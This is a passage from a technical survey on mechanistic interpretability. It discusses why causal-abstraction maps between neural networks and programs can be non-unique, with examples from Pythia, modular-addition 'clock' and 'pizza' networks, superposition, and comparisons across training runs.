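The recipe does not depend on this particular program. The variable *v* could be any of the 14 non-constant functions of *a* and *b*. The program's last line must give the right answer when *v* has its ordinary value. When an intervention has given *v* the other value, the last line can give either output for each of the four inputs, which makes 16 possibilities. Network H therefore fits 14 × 16 = 224 programs with one yes-or-no variable, or 112 if programs that differ only by exchanging the two values of *v* count as one. These programs all give the same outputs on ordinary inputs but differ in what happens after an intervention, yet each has a map under which it passes every swap.

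Even with ordinary maps, an explanation may not be unique. In network E, which stores the lamp's state twice, one can swap either the number that the display reads or a suitable sum of two others. Méloux and colleagues showed this more generally in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Sutter and colleagues summarise the result as showing that several programs can align with one network, and one program can align with several parts of a network. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that this affects both researchers who start from a program and look for its variables and those who first isolate a circuit and then interpret it.

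If two programs differ only in the names of their values, it doesn't matter which one a researcher reports. But the 112 programs for network H make different predictions, so at most one of them can describe what happens when a given part of the network changes.

### Do real networks meet the premises?

The possible digital images and strings of text are countable, while positions and speeds are uncountable if they can be any real numbers. But a computer stores numbers with finite precision, which also limits the activations to finitely many settings, so the argument from uncountably many settings no longer applies exactly. This hardly matters in practice, because a layer of 16 activations with 32 bits each has $2^{512}$ settings, far more than any set of swaps could use up.

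The assumption that layers are injective is more serious, since many networks set negative numbers to zero and so discard information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a Transformer with random initial weights is injective with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Two different inputs can produce the same hidden state in a layer only if some weight has the exact value determined by the other weights. A random real number has probability zero of having that value, and the probability remains zero across all pairs of inputs because there are only countably many. The proof does not cover trained networks, but the researchers compared the hidden states of 1,280,000 random inputs in a small trained network and found no two alike. Nine repetitions gave the same result.

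Policies with memory are the most likely exceptions. Network A keeps only the sign of its state, so many different histories lead to the same point. The recurrent networks that van Rossem and Saxe trained on parity also merged hidden states as they learned. But states that merge in training may still differ slightly, and even a tiny difference is enough for the theorem to apply.

The third premise can fail in language models because the output layer may be unable to make some words the top choice, though this seems to be rare in practice. Most policies have only a few actions, and some setting of the activations probably produces each one. The fourth premise requires only a large enough network.

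Equal outputs are easy to check on a sample but hard to prove. Because the theorem assumes equal outputs, it doesn't match a network with a program for a different task, and "any program" means any program with the same outputs as the network.

### Learning the maps

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds one. They returned to hierarchical equality, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. Their networks had three layers of 16 neurons and were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers compared three kinds of map: one that assigns individual neurons to variables, one that can rotate a layer, and a non-linear one that passes the layer through a reversible network (one whose input can be computed from its output) of up to ten layers.

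Of the three programs tried, one compares each pair separately and then compares the results. Another stores only the comparison of the first pair. The last stores a copy of the first object and does the rest in a single step.

Where the variables appeared to be stored depended on the kind of map. With rotations, the two programs that store comparisons fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which might suggest that the network stores the comparisons only in its early layers. With the non-linear map, both programs fitted almost perfectly in every layer.

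Accuracy for the program that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every map. The theorem covers this program too, so the researchers looked into the failure. When they trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of those swaps right. With 1,280,000 swaps it never got above 55%, even on the ones it had trained on, probably because the map was too small to represent the complicated function needed. The network had also pushed many of its states close together. In the third layer, the two closest states in the sample were typically 0.0003 apart, while the closest two with different outputs were 0.09 apart. A map would have to magnify these differences to recover which object came first.

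The same method also worked on randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing. In the best of five runs, the most powerful map scored over 80% for the program that compares both pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps gradually scored higher.

### Untrained language models

A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models for which many checkpoints from training are available. The task was indirect-object identification. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi, the words "Kristi gave it to" should lead to "Juana". The program has one variable:

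`same_order := the giver is the person named first`
`answer := second name if same_order else first name`

The researchers tried models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the untrained versions of all four. Its accuracy on the two smaller models was lower after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information.

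The fifth premise fails for an untrained model, so these results don't follow from the theorem. But the construction uses that premise only for runs where no swap has an effect. When base and source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, so the untrained model's answer stays the same. For two different sentences, the map can be chosen to produce activations that make even a random output layer give the right name a higher score.

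The researchers followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000. Maps with four and eight layers were nearly perfect from the start, except that the four-layer map dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. The score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five models that had different random seeds, one never learned the task. Another learned it but could not be aligned even with the non-linear map, which the researchers suspect they had not trained well enough.

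### Two programs for one network

The Pythia results show that a high score can occur without any competence in the network. Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues asks whether the score can pick out the right program when the answer is known. The task has three pairs of objects. With $p$, $q$ and $r$ for "the first, second and third pair match", two programs give the same outputs:

`out := (p AND q) OR (q AND r)`
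`out := q AND (p OR r)`

The first program stores the results of its two ANDs before combining them. The second stores *q* and the result of its OR. The researchers used interchange intervention training to build a separate set of networks to follow each program. They then froze the networks and tried to fit both programs to the second layer.

| Network trained to follow | Rotation, same program | Rotation, other program | Non-linear map, either program |
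|---|---|---|---|
| First program | about 100% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| Second program | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

Rotations distinguished the two programs, but the non-linear map didn't. This is stronger evidence against the non-linear map than the results for untrained networks, because here there was a program to find. The result is weaker as evidence for rotations, because training had placed each variable in particular neurons, which guaranteed that a rotation would be sufficient. An ordinary network may not arrange its variables this way.

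### The dilemma

Someone who allows only linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and may miss variables encoded non-linearly, which there is evidence that some networks have. Allowing every map will reveal those variables, along with many others that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to choose a limit between the two extremes.

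For network H, allowing only rotations is enough to exclude the bad program. With input 2 as the base and input 1 as the source, the program sets *v* to 0 and predicts the output 0. But the two hidden states are only 0.01 apart, and swapping a coordinate after a rotation can't move the base further than that. So $x$ stays close to 1 and the network's output stays 1.

Rotations are not a complete safeguard, however. In the Pythia experiments they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Geiger and colleagues report that neuroscientists, who face the same choice when they relate brain recordings to models, have criticised linear maps both as too permissive and as too restrictive. One could instead require a map to be "natural", or to respect an independent account of what the network's states represent.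 Such a rule would need a justification other than control over the network, since unrestricted maps already provide that.

### Charging for complexity

An alternative to restricting the kind of map would be to count the map's length as part of the explanation's length. The map for network H needed 12 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. For $N$ inputs, a map built the same way needs $N(N-1)$ entries, which is 999,000 for a thousand inputs. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable numbers however many inputs there are. With more inputs, the program for network H and its map would soon be longer than a list of the network's answers.

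Researchers who used probes had a similar debate, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the labels. Some measured how well the probe could learn arbitrary labels and adjusted for it. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or counted the bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues note that the researchers never reached agreement. It is hard to say how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity.

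The whole curve is informative even without an agreed rate. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the simplest map that fitted the program well had several layers before training and one layer afterwards. The eight-layer result alone would not have shown this change. The drop suggests that training brought the model's states closer to the program's variable. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined to think that the variable is linear in the trained model, because the score for rotations followed the model's performance, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

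### Unseen inputs and untrained networks

A map that works by memorising should fail on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not, and the untrained models still scored 100%. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked on the untrained model, while the trained model still scored 100% with the non-linear map and fairly high with rotations.

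This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to keep non-linear maps. It also shows that "unseen" cases must differ from the training data in a way that matters to the program. A random split of the data was no test for the untrained models. New inputs alone also failed to separate the two programs for three pairs of objects, since the non-linear map fitted both programs on swaps held back from its training.

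Testing a map on new inputs is only a limited reply to the theorem, because the map that the theorem describes is correct for every possible input and would pass any such test. Testing restricts how a researcher may find a map but doesn't change which maps exist. It indirectly penalizes complexity, because a map that has to be inferred from a sample must have some regularity that the sample reveals.

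Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is simpler. If both score 100%, as the larger Pythia models did with the non-linear map, the score is no evidence of what training produced. With rotations, the score rose during training, so some of it reflects what the model learned. But this comparison can only show that the map is too powerful. For the task with three pairs, untrained networks often scored above 80% with non-linear maps, and trained ones scored nearly 100%. A researcher could see that improvement even with the wrong program.

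### Must the map explain?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their view, a network can implement a program in a minimal sense under any invertible map, and this sense is useful because it guarantees control. Someone who has the map for network H can set *v* and get the output that the program predicts. They regard the proof as a method for finding such controls, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains the network's behaviour.

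Their reason is that people rarely want to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They want to know what a system will do in new situations or after further training, and often the task has no sharp boundary. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are both matched or both mismatched. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work immediately for a pair of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. This prediction assumes that comparing the arrows sets the same internal variable for "same" that comparing the faces did. The table for network H has no information about a fifth input, so it can't support such a prediction.

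They also cite experiments on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped predict behaviour on altered tasks. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira.

They overstate one point when they write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary interventions even with reversible networks of several layers. That is true of the program that copies the first object, but training did find the interventions for most of the other programs, including the one for untrained Pythia models. The theorem's maps are therefore also a practical danger.

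The reply is persuasive about what an explanation is for, but it doesn't settle which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to vary with the kind of system and the task. For a policy, the reply at least suggests a test. All six of the taxi networks that Gross checked completed two jobs with certainty, but only four completed a third. If a researcher fitted the same refuelling program to all six on the two-job version, the fit would explain little unless the map also indicated which two would fail the third job.

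### Comparing networks with each other

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is, so they do not have to choose a map to a program. They make variants of each network by changing components that do not contribute to the behaviour. If the two networks work in the same way, a variant of one should be no closer to its own original than to the other network. Their score is near 1 when these distances do not distinguish the networks, and near 0 when they do.

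They tested this on Transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six hand-written programs served as known answers, with 100 networks for each. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On indirect-object identification, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

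Such a comparison can show that two networks differ even when one program fits both under a free enough map. But it still faces the dilemma, because Sun and Toneva measure distance by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's. Two networks could carry out the same steps and still be rated as far apart if only one of them encodes a variable linearly.

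## How differences in representation limit the relations

A simple map from one network to a program can fail when applied to another network that does the same job, even if the second network is only a rearranged copy of the first.

### Units in another order or on another scale

If two neurons in a layer trade places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the next layer receives the same sum as before. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this permutation symmetry. A layer of 32 neurons has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders, and the network computes the same function with all of them. Neurons that output $\max(0, z)$ also allow rescaling. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ changes nothing, because

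$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\max(0, \alpha z) = \max(0, z).$$

Unlike reordering, free rescaling does not work for every activation function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh as cases where it fails.

The two-layer lamp network had the state $(u, w)$ after its first layer, and $u - 2w$ gave the new value of *lamp*. Suppose we swap the two neurons and make $w$ ten times larger, so that the state becomes $(10w, u)$. The old map, "the first number minus twice the second", now gives nonsense:

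| Stored value, press | Old state | Old map | New state | Old map on new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | −2 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | −2 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | (10, 2) | 6 |

The map "the second number minus a fifth of the first" works for the new network. Reordering and rescaling can therefore stop a known map from working, but they don't change whether a simulation or a causal abstraction exists.

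Differences in representation can still cause a search to miss a match if it allows only some maps. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which can undo a reordering but not a rescaling. In network B, the state makes quarter turns through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a rotation by 45 degrees gave two variables, `u` and `v`, that passed every swap. Suppose the network instead stores ten times the first coordinate and divides it by ten wherever it uses it. With (0, −1) as the base and (10, 0) as the source, swapping `u` after the same rotation gives (5.5, 4.5). The program predicts "off", but the network compares 4.5 with 0.55 and shows "on". No other rotation passes every swap, but a search that allowed any invertible linear map could recover the match.

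An attention head uses its query and key weights only as a product, so an invertible change to one can cancel a change to the other, just as 6 × 2 and 3 × 4 are both 12. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore compares heads by this product and by the corresponding product of value and output weights. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) instead modifies the network itself. It studies Transformers that classify a point from labelled examples in the prompt, where renumbering the coordinates of every point should not change the answer. A fixed renumbering inside a layer would have no effect, because the weights could compensate for it, so the method draws a new random one every time the network runs. This makes an algorithm easier to extract, but the network was built for that purpose.

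### Several features in the same units

A network can store more features than it has units if few of the features are active at once, which is called superposition. Suppose a network J uses two numbers to store which of three lamps are lit. Each lamp has a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two, and the state is the sum of the directions of all lit lamps. A lamp is read as lit if the state's component along its direction is more than 0.4.

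| Lamps that should be on | Along 1 | Along 2 | Along 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The display is correct as long as the three lamps are never all on at once. The other seven combinations each have a different network state, so a function from network states to program states exists and a simulation is unaffected.

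Constructive abstraction fails, however, because it requires a separate part of the network for each variable, and no alignment map can divide two coordinates into three parts. Suppose only lamp 2 is on in the base and only lamp 1 is on in the source. Copying the component along lamp 1's direction from the source to the base changes the three components to 1, 0.25 and −1.25, so lamp 1 turns on as predicted, but lamp 2 turns off. Sutter and colleagues say that matching variables with separate sets of neurons may be too strict because some neurons respond to several concepts. Rotating the layer first helps only if the layer has enough dimensions for all the variables.

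The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment. For network J the list would have three entries. But the order of the list is arbitrary, so the first problem returns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, which makes it hard to follow a feature through training. One solution is to use crosscoders, which learn a shared list for several networks.

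Evidence from policies is limited. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports training sparse autoencoders from five random seeds on the activations of two robot policies, X-VLA and Cosmos. The most consistent features were active at similar times across seeds. In X-VLA, most of these features stayed inactive until the robot began to handle an object. This evidence is weak because the comparison used only the five most stable features in one recorded run. It also varied only the autoencoder's seed, not the policy's, so it can't show whether a retrained policy would have the same features.

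*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes an experiment that did vary the policies. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and forced the agents' features through two dimensions, much as in network J. Agents that initially favoured different actions developed different interference between features. A correction that separates the features of one policy may therefore fail on another that learned the same task.

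### A variable that no straight line can read

Network B represents "on" as (0, 1) or (0, −1) and "off" as (1, 0) or (−1, 0). No straight line can separate the "on" points from the "off" points, because the origin is the midpoint of both pairs and would have to lie on both sides of the line. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four points correctly.

The difference of the squared coordinates gets all four right. The value of $b^2 - a^2$ is 1 at both "on" points and −1 at both "off" points. A press moves $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, so the new value is

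$$a^2 - b^2 = -(b^2 - a^2).$$

The number $a^2 - b^2$ changes sign at each press, from any point in the plane, just as network A's state does, so it is a refinement mapping from network B to network A. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would get at most 75% accuracy and might conclude that network B does not reliably represent the lamp's state.

Trained networks also store information in forms that linear methods miss. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) examines recurrent networks that memorise a sequence and then repeat it. Some of them encode each item's position by the magnitude at which they store the item, roughly like packing the digits 3, 5 and 2 into the number 3.52. Reading the 5 requires first removing the 3, which no fixed weighted sum can do. Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only this solution,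 which the researchers call an onion. Networks with 128 or more stored each position in its own linear subspace, though their states were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. A linear test might therefore succeed on one network and fail on a smaller one trained for the same task.

One remedy is to give the method squares and products of activations as extra inputs. With two activations this adds three inputs, but with 512 it adds 131,328. Each extension also brings the method closer to allowing a map that can fit any program.

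### Values that move while the network remembers them

Even when a network represents a variable linearly, the direction that holds it may change over time. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies networks that receive a number and must output it after a delay. When the goal is to keep weights small, the best network holds the number in a single direction until the output is due. The best networks for keeping activity low resemble a chain, in which the signal carrying the number passes through many perpendicular directions, grows along the way, and reaches the output direction around the time it is needed. Ordinary training tends towards the first design.

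In the chain, a map fitted just after the input arrives uses the wrong direction a few steps later. A refinement mapping has to work at every step, so it must cover all the stages.

The stages are hard to find because, in the low-activity networks, the directions with the largest activity were not the ones that most affected the output. People often start by keeping only the few directions in which activations vary most, which here would discard directions that matter. Qian and Pehlevan instead calculated how much a small change along each direction would affect the output. The low-activity networks were also the most sensitive to noise. This is a problem for approximate relations, because small mismatches between network and program can grow along the chain.

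### No natural place to cut

A program with finitely many states has to divide a continuous value somewhere. Suppose a driving policy keeps a fading record $x$ of recent hazards, starting at 0. At each step,

$$x' = \frac{x + i}{2},$$

where $i$ is 1 if a sensor reports a hazard and 0 if not. The policy brakes if the new value is at least $c$.

Any exact program must distinguish values on either side of $c$, as well as values that will be on different sides one step later. Since $x'$ is at least $c$ exactly when $x$ is at least $2c - i$, the program needs another cut at $2c$ or $2c - 1$, whichever lies between 0 and 1. That cut requires a further one in the same way.

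For $c = 1/3$ the next cut is at 2/3, and the one after that is back at 1/3. Three states are therefore enough, and they form a readable program:

`level := min(2, level + 1) if hazard else max(0, level - 1)`
`brake := level >= 1`

For $c = 0.34$, there are 21 distinct cuts before one repeats, so the smallest exact program has 22 states. If $c$ is irrational, the cuts never repeat and no finite program is exact. Nothing in training favors thresholds like 1/3 that allow a small exact program.

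An approximate relation may not solve this, because an error rate measured on one mix of inputs can be far too low for another. If hazards occur independently with probability 1/2 at each step, $x$ spreads evenly between 0 and 1, and the three-state program disagrees with the 0.34 network only when $x$ lies between 1/3 and 0.34, which happens in about one step in 150. But suppose the sensor reports hazards for a long stretch and then alternates between "no hazard" and "hazard". After each "no hazard", $x$ gets closer to 1/3 from above, and from the fourth one onwards the program brakes and the network does not, so they disagree at every other step.

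The program can avoid cutting by keeping the number and updating it with `trace := (trace + hazard) / 2`. This is exact, and it is readable for one number, but a program for a policy with hundreds of such numbers would need a meaningful name for each.

### The clock and the pizza

The obstacles so far come from differences in how networks store the same information. Networks may also reach the same answers by different steps. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known example, using Transformers trained to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59.

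The solution known at the time, the "clock", is the one Nanda and others had described in terms of waves for addition modulo 113. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles, which requires multiplication because $\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$. When the researchers held the attention constant, the network learned another method, which they called the "pizza". It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle and determines which slice of the circle contains it.

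On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does that of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 o'clock, so the answer 4 belongs to the line through 2 and 8, and every other answer has its own line. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is the centre, whether they are 1 and 7, with the sum 8, or 2 and 8, with the sum 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. It got 32.8% of answers right when the researchers kept just one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

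Because of this weakness, the pizza network's score for the correct answer depends strongly on the distance between the two inputs, while the clock network's score hardly does. On a scale where 0 means that distance explains all the variation, the pizza network measured 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. As the researchers raised the share of ordinary attention from none to full, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly sharply. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did.

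Both programs give the same answers, so tests of outputs cannot favour one, and a causal test can do so only if it limits the maps. Let $m$ be the midpoint, written as a complex number. Then

$$m^2 = \cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha - \beta}{2}\big)\, e^{i(\alpha + \beta)}.$$

Squaring doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives the angle the clock computes. The squares that revealed the lamp in network B would therefore also make a pizza network look like a clock, because the map would do the multiplication that distinguishes the clock. Whether a quadratic map is acceptable depends on which programs one wants to tell apart.

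Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They examined the values that enter the first layer of neurons in networks that included two published by Zhong and colleagues. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, the values entering neurons that share a frequency form a flat disc of midpoints, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. They also compared the two designs across hundreds of training runs and found them almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

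They also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side. These networks keep both circles, in four dimensions, and adding the circles together gives the disc of midpoints. A linear map can therefore compute the pizza's midpoint from these networks' representations, but no linear map can recover those representations from the midpoint, because it no longer contains the two separate numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes clocks and pizzas as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, but notes that they differ at a low level.

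There is strong evidence that the networks share a first step, but their later steps may still differ, and the difference in their outputs still needs an explanation. A program that specifies only "combine the results from several circles" may fit all of these networks, while one that specifies how to combine two points may fit only some of them.

### A circle that the computation bypasses

Language models represent months and weekdays on circles, so one might expect them to answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, does something else:

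`total := offset + number of the month`
`answer := month with number (total mod 12)`

In this question, August is month 8 and the offset is 6, so the total is 14, which becomes February. The circle is present at the word "August". But the model combines the month with the offset at layer 18, at the last position of the question, and the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position before layers 22 to 25.

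The researchers copied states between tasks to test whether the state from the August question holds 14 or 2, since copying it into another question about months would produce February either way. When they copied it into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of such swaps gave the predicted total, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and none gave a month. The copied states also distinguished totals of 9 and 21, which both correspond to September. Copying the state from "6+8=" into a question about months produced February about as reliably as the model answers such questions without a swap.

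The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. At layer 18, it depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Erasing them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while erasing all the others in that layer lowered it only to 86%.

The two-line program also explains some of the model's mistakes. Among questions about months that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of swaps into addition gave the correct total. In those cases, the first line had worked but the second had not. A program that moved around a circle of twelve would not compute a total at all.

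Feucht and colleagues studied only addition questions in one model, and they did not work out how the model carries out the second line. One of their tests, which overwrote the decimal circles directly, needed a tenfold amplification, so the altered states were probably far from natural ones. The swaps between tasks have less of this weakness, so they are better evidence. For the relations, the finding means that a map can be correct at one position and layer but provide little information about the variable the next step operates on.

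### Comparing networks without a program

If maps to programs are so fragile, one could ask only whether two networks work in the same way, as Sun and Toneva do with their variants of each network. In each of $n$ rounds, their test asks two questions: is the first network's variant closer to the first network than the second network is, and is the second network's variant closer to the second than the first is? With $s$ for the total number of yeses, the score is

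$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

The score is 1 if half the answers are yes and 0 if all of them are.

For the six hand-written programs, the average of 0.43 among the different sorting methods corresponds to about 79% yes answers, and the 0.01 between sorting and counting corresponds to more than 99%. So the test detects that two sorting methods differ, and that they differ less from each other than from counting.

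Sun and Toneva's results on trained models are harder to interpret. The GPT-2 and Pythia families scored low against each other, as expected, but two of the Pythia models were unusually close to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48, higher than the score for two ways of sorting a list, so it seems unwise to compare scores across experiments.

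The test measures closeness with linear functions, so it can miss relations like the one between networks A and B. Network A's state is +1 at both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and −1 at both (0, 1) and (0, −1). The points in each pair cancel out, so the best linear prediction of either network's state from the other's is a constant. The measure therefore detects no similarity between the two networks, even though they are bisimilar. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear similarity may not suit curved representations and suggest broader measures for later work.

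### From one training run to the next

Much of the evidence on how solutions vary between training runs comes from neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks as models of brain circuits. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues measured such differences by comparing the behaviour, internal dynamics and weights of 3,400 networks across four tasks.

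The variation may affect only part of a network. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task developed several internal structures, but the group of neurons behind one of the rhythms stayed largely separate across runs. A claim about that group could therefore hold for a new network even if claims about the other neurons do not.

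Networks can also look more different than they are. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the architecture altered the representations but often left the underlying dynamics the same, as shown by the arrangement of their fixed points (states that the network's update leaves unchanged). The 2021 study similarly reduced each network's dynamics to a graph, and all the networks then fell into a handful of classes. Such a graph resembles an extracted state machine and does not depend on the order or scale of the units.

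This kind of check is rarely possible for large language models because developers seldom release several training runs of the same model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) names Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions. But many of the policies in these studies are small enough to retrain, so a researcher could fit a map on one run, allow only corrections for order and scale on the others, and report how often the same program still passes.
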